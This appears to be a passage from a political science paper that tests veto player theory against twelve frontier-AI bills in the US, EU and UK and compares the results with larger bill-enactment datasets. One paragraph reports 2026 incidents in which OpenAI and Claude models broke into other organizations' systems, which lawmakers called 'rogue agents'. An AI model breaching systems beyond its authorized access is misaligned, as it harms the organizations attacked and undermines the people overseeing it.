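| RAISE Act, New York | Assembly, Senate, governor | Simple majorities | Hochul had not committed herself | No state safety duties | Signed with agreed changes, 2025 |
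| SB 315, Illinois | House, Senate, governor | Simple majorities | Unclear | No state safety duties | Enacted, 2026 |
| SB 813, California | Assembly, Senate, governor | Simple majorities | Unclear | No official status for outside evaluators | Enacted |
| Ban on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill | House, Senate, president | Simple majorities | Four Republican senators opposed it, one more than it could lose | State laws stand | Removed, July 2025 |
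| Preemption in the 2025 defense bill | House, Senate, president | 60 in the Senate | Senate Democrats had voted against the July ban | State laws stand | Dropped, December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | House, Senate, president | 60 in the Senate | The House committee chair would not say when he would hold a vote | State laws stand; no federal duties | Waiting in committee |
| Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | House, Senate, president | 60 in the Senate | The Commerce Committee's senior Democrat had voiced concerns | State laws stand; no federal duties | No agreed text |
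| UK frontier bill | The governing party in the House of Commons | Simple majority | Labour had promised binding rules | No binding duties | No government bill |

SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the bill among enacted laws. According to the paper, a state agency can give this status to groups that show expertise, independence and documented methods.

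### Counting players and reading their positions

The number of veto players poorly predicted which measures passed. Fewer veto players should make legislating easier, but Britain, with only one, has passed nothing, while the EU, with two, passed both of its measures. The other nine measures each faced three veto players, so the number cannot explain why four of them passed and five did not.

Counting each of the 27 national governments in the Council as a veto player would be a mistake, because none of them could stop the AI Act alone. It would also make the theory look worse, since the EU would then have by far the most players and still have passed the broadest law in the table.

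The voting threshold predicted which measures passed better than the number of veto players did. None of the three measures that needed 60 votes in the Senate has passed, compared with six of the other nine. However, the 60-vote measures all came from the same chamber within about a year, and none reached a cloture vote.

The most reluctant player's position gives these forecasts:

| Forecast from the earlier position | Measures | What happened |
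|---|---|---|
| Pass | Digital Omnibus, SB 53 | Both passed |
| Pass | UK frontier bill | No bill so far |
| Fail | 2025 ban on state AI laws, 2025 defense bill preemption | Both failed |
| Depends on which government was decisive | AI Act's model rules | Passed |
| No forecast | SB 1047, RAISE Act, SB 315, SB 813, FRONTIER Act, Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | Three passed, one vetoed, two unfinished |

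Veto players' positions correctly predicted the outcome in four of the five cases where they allowed a clear forecast. The number of veto players was a worse predictor, but positions allowed no forecast for half the measures, mostly because governors often don't say where they stand until a bill reaches them. SB 1047 would count as another success if Newsom's veto message were used as evidence of his position, but that would be relying on hindsight.

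The result also looks better than it should because some veto players' positions became clear only days before the decision. Newsom hinted at his support for SB 53 only a week before he signed it. A year earlier, he had criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by size and cost, and SB 53 kept the same computing threshold, so a forecast based on that objection would have wrongly predicted a veto. In the fight over the 2025 ban, Senator Blackburn had a deal with Senator Cruz on Sunday, June 29, and abandoned it on Monday. A forecast that the ban would survive would therefore have been reversed by Monday night.

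The AI Act is an ambiguous case for a similar reason. In December 2023, when Poland shared the concerns of France, Germany and Italy, an analyst might have expected a blocking minority. Once Germany announced its support in January 2024, passage was the safe forecast. The decisive player was whichever government was the fourth most reluctant, and no government had to identify itself as that one.

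Blackburn's 2026 package, which combined preemption with online protections for children, was narrower than the ban. It would have displaced only state laws on the subjects it covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

Her new terms did not suit all the others whose consent she needed. House Energy and Commerce staff were discussing their own children's bill, which would probably leave out the duty of care that is central to the Kids Online Safety Act. A change that wins over one veto player can therefore lose the support of another, and an analyst who follows only the most reluctant player may miss that loss.

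### Two California bills with the same players

SB 1047 and SB 53 make the best comparison among the twelve measures. Both had the same sponsor and needed approval from the same governor and two chambers with large Democratic majorities. The number of veto players and the voting rules were the same for both bills, so they cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. But the expert report and Anthropic's endorsement may also have changed what Newsom would accept, in which case the concessions only partly explain why he signed it.

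Illinois has the same number of veto players as California and the same simple majorities, but within a year of SB 53 it passed a stricter law, which its governor accepted. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by independent professionals from 2028, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53, even though it would not have started until 2030.

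Illinois's governor may have been more willing than Newsom to accept audits, Newsom may also have been willing but never had the chance, or opinion may have shifted by 2026. California has since enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws don't prove that Newsom would have signed SB 53 with audits in it, because recognizing auditors is easier on developers than requiring developers to hire them.

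### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It then won a large majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can only delay its bills. Given the number of veto players and their stated position, binding regulation should have been easier to pass in Britain than in any other case in the table.

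Tsebelis would answer that having few veto players makes change possible but does not ensure it. But that answer holds only if the manifesto was a poor guide to what ministers wanted.

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 the UK government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Treating each department as a veto player, as Bonoli did with an earlier British government, would again be open to Ganghof's objection unless the analyst can say beforehand which minister has the power to stop a bill.

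Parliament does not seem to be the obstacle. In September more than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, which leaves open whether it would accept milder duties.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members out of eleven, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine AI models or halt unsafe ones. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause risky training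 or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The report makes a revolt by Labour backbenchers against a safety bill seem unlikely, though the committee's members cannot speak for all of them.

Ministers' statements grew stronger in the fall. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that his announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

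On November 30, Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

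Burnham's emphasis on an international agreement suggests a reason for the delay unrelated to vetoes. As Narayan said, companies outside Britain develop much of the technology that Britain will depend on, so ministers may want safer models and still doubt that a British law would produce them. Ganghof distinguishes between wanting an outcome and wanting a particular policy. The manifesto is good evidence that Labour wanted safe AI, but weaker evidence that ministers thought a national law was the way to get it.

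Britain may also get new powers without a frontier bill. In October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If the clause becomes law, Britain will fit the theory's prediction much better, because a government with a single veto player will have turned a proposal into law within months.

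### Public concern, incidents, industry and weaker bills

Public concern is a rival explanation for which measures passed. In one exit poll from November 2026, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the poll combined the two subjects, it does not separate concern about catastrophic risks from concern about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

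Public concern explains the pattern in the table poorly. Gold had described the Cruz–Klobuchar proposal as the most likely route to a law that year, but the talks stalled about five weeks before that election, when senators had good reason to show voters that they were acting. Attention can also make agreement harder, because parties start to use the issue against each other. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces how early AI policymaking in the United States, which at first seemed bipartisan, became partisan.

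The incidents of summer 2026 might have mattered more than general concern. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had breached other organizations' systems. These incidents cannot explain why the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act passed, because all three passed earlier. They did lead to new proposals in Congress. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* links the push for stronger rules, including Senator Mark Warner's risk management bill, to alarm over rogue agents. According to Lau and colleagues, House members from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus of more than two dozen, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. By December 1, however, neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a frontier-AI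 law in response.

A shock like this poses a problem for veto player theory as well as for its rivals. The theory implies that systems with many veto players adapt slowly to sudden events, but Ganghof points out that a shock can also change what the players want. If they all come to agree, the number of veto players hardly matters. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts as large as Margaret Thatcher's in Britain. Tsebelis attributed this to the absence of other veto players, but Australia's Senate could have blocked the cuts. Ganghof argues that finance ministers of all parties had come to believe that high rates no longer worked.

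If the 2026 incidents have a similar effect, Republican and Democratic senators should move closer together on frontier safety, and a bill could pass under the same sixty-vote rule that stopped earlier ones. There are a few signs of this. Cruz said in November that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, and Trump said he did not mind guardrails. But a few months is too short to tell whether their preferences have changed or only their language.

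Industry support has a mixed record as a predictor of passage. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which passed, but industry groups also backed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws, which failed. That November, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. Weeks after the estimate, congressional leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill.

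Industry support probably helps a bill most when it removes a reason for a veto player to block it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to Saxena. The FRONTIER Act covers all three but has not had a hearing. Developers may also agree on audits in principle but disagree about who should pay for them or what happens when a company fails one.

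The remaining explanation, that weak bills pass and strong ones fail, fits only some of the cases. SB 53 passed and was weaker than SB 1047, which failed. Governor Hochul reduced the penalties in the RAISE Act. Some states chose very mild measures. Connecticut set up a pilot program in 2026 with up to five verification organizations, and Virginia asked a state commission to study whether such organizations would be useful. But the 2025 ban failed even after Blackburn and Cruz weakened it, and the AI Act and SB 315 passed with binding duties that opponents elsewhere had removed.

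This last explanation overlaps with veto player theory, which also predicts that sponsors will weaken a bill until every required player accepts it. But if every required player would accept a strong bill, veto player theory predicts that it will pass, while a rule that only weak bills pass predicts that it will fail. SB 315 is the best candidate for such a case, but without a record of what Illinois's governor wanted beforehand, it is only weak evidence for veto player theory.

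### Passage rates and larger samples

Twelve measures are too few for a proper test, and they are not a random sample. Half of them passed, a far higher share than for state AI bills in general, because prominent bills are more likely than others to survive until a decision is required. A bill that a committee ignored in its first month would never appear in such a table. The cases also overlap, since Newsom had a veto over three of the measures and the US Senate was an obstacle to four.

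Small changes in coding would also alter the results. The House committee chair's silence about the FRONTIER Act could count as reluctance, as could the concerns about the Cruz–Klobuchar proposal from Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. Veto players' positions would then have predicted six of seven outcomes correctly, if neither measure passes. If Hochul's silence also counts as reluctance, the RAISE Act becomes a second wrong prediction.

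Larger samples reduce these problems, though they usually cover all AI bills and not just frontier measures. Several counts give a sense of how often bills pass:

- For 2023, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites 191 state AI bills, of which 14 became law.
- For the first half of 2025, Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found 260 state measures, of which 22 had passed by June 27.
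- For Congress in 2023 and 2024, the Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University reports more than 150 AI bills and no laws.
- For state bills on all subjects, *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) gives an enactment rate of over 30 percent.

The table adds Nay's figures for Congress and the count that Broadband Breakfast takes from the technology trade group.

| Bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
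|---|---|---|---|
| State AI bills, 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| State AI bills, 2025, to June 27 | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| State AI bills, 2025, trade group's count | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| AI bills in Congress, 2023–24 | Over 150 | 0 | 0% |
| All state bills | Over 100,000 | – | Over 30% |
| All bills in Congress, 2001–15 | Nearly 70,000 | 2,513 | About 4% |

State AI bills pass much less often than state bills in general. Part of the difference may come from routine bills, which raise the general average because nobody opposes them. Several legislators may also introduce similar AI bills when only one can pass.

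The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Consumer Federation of America (2025) found 219 AI bills signed into law in 2025 by mid-September, far more than the trade group's 131 for the whole year. The federation stresses that most AI bills are not substantive or apply only to particular sectors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills in 2025, leaving out bills on government use that put no direct duties on industry. Nine laws regulating particular uses of AI passed that year.

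Party control explains less of this than one might expect. States that Trump won in 2024 enacted about as many AI laws each, on average, as the other states did. They passed 62 percent of the 219 laws, according to the Consumer Federation, and they make up 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62 percent.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, is the largest study of what happens to state AI bills. It covers 1,419 bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026 and uses a two-stage hurdle model. The first stage estimates a bill's chance of reaching a floor vote, and the second estimates its chance of becoming law once it has reached the floor. Multiplying the two gives the bill's overall chance of becoming law. Estimating that overall chance in a single step might hide a factor that matters at only one stage.

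Khan and colleagues found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement across party lines was decisive for enactment. The committee result supports including committee chairs in a study of AI legislation, but it may not be specific to AI. *How Predictable is Your State?* reports that only 41 percent of all state bills get floor action. Over 30 percent are enacted, so roughly three in four bills that reach the floor become law, and committees are the larger obstacle for state bills in general.

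The importance of cross-party agreement is more surprising, since most states have one-party control and need only simple majorities. This may be because bills that both parties support are usually less controversial, so they also divide the majority party less. If so, cross-party agreement would indicate that a bill is easy to pass rather than cause it to pass.

The study also found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Enactment rates for legislation in general, over 30 percent for states and about 4 percent for Congress, differ by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that most of the gap has little to do with AI.

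*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* comes closer to testing veto players' preferences. It analyzes state AI bills using logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more co-sponsors were also more likely to pass, as were bills in states with more technology workers and more capable institutions. According to Grossmann in *Making AI policy*, political scientist Chinnu Parinandi similarly finds that party alignment and institutional capacity influence which kinds of AI policy states adopt.

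The alignment result matches what absorption predicts, but it holds only on average. Based on alignment alone, SB 1047 should have been one of the bills most likely to become law in the country, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.
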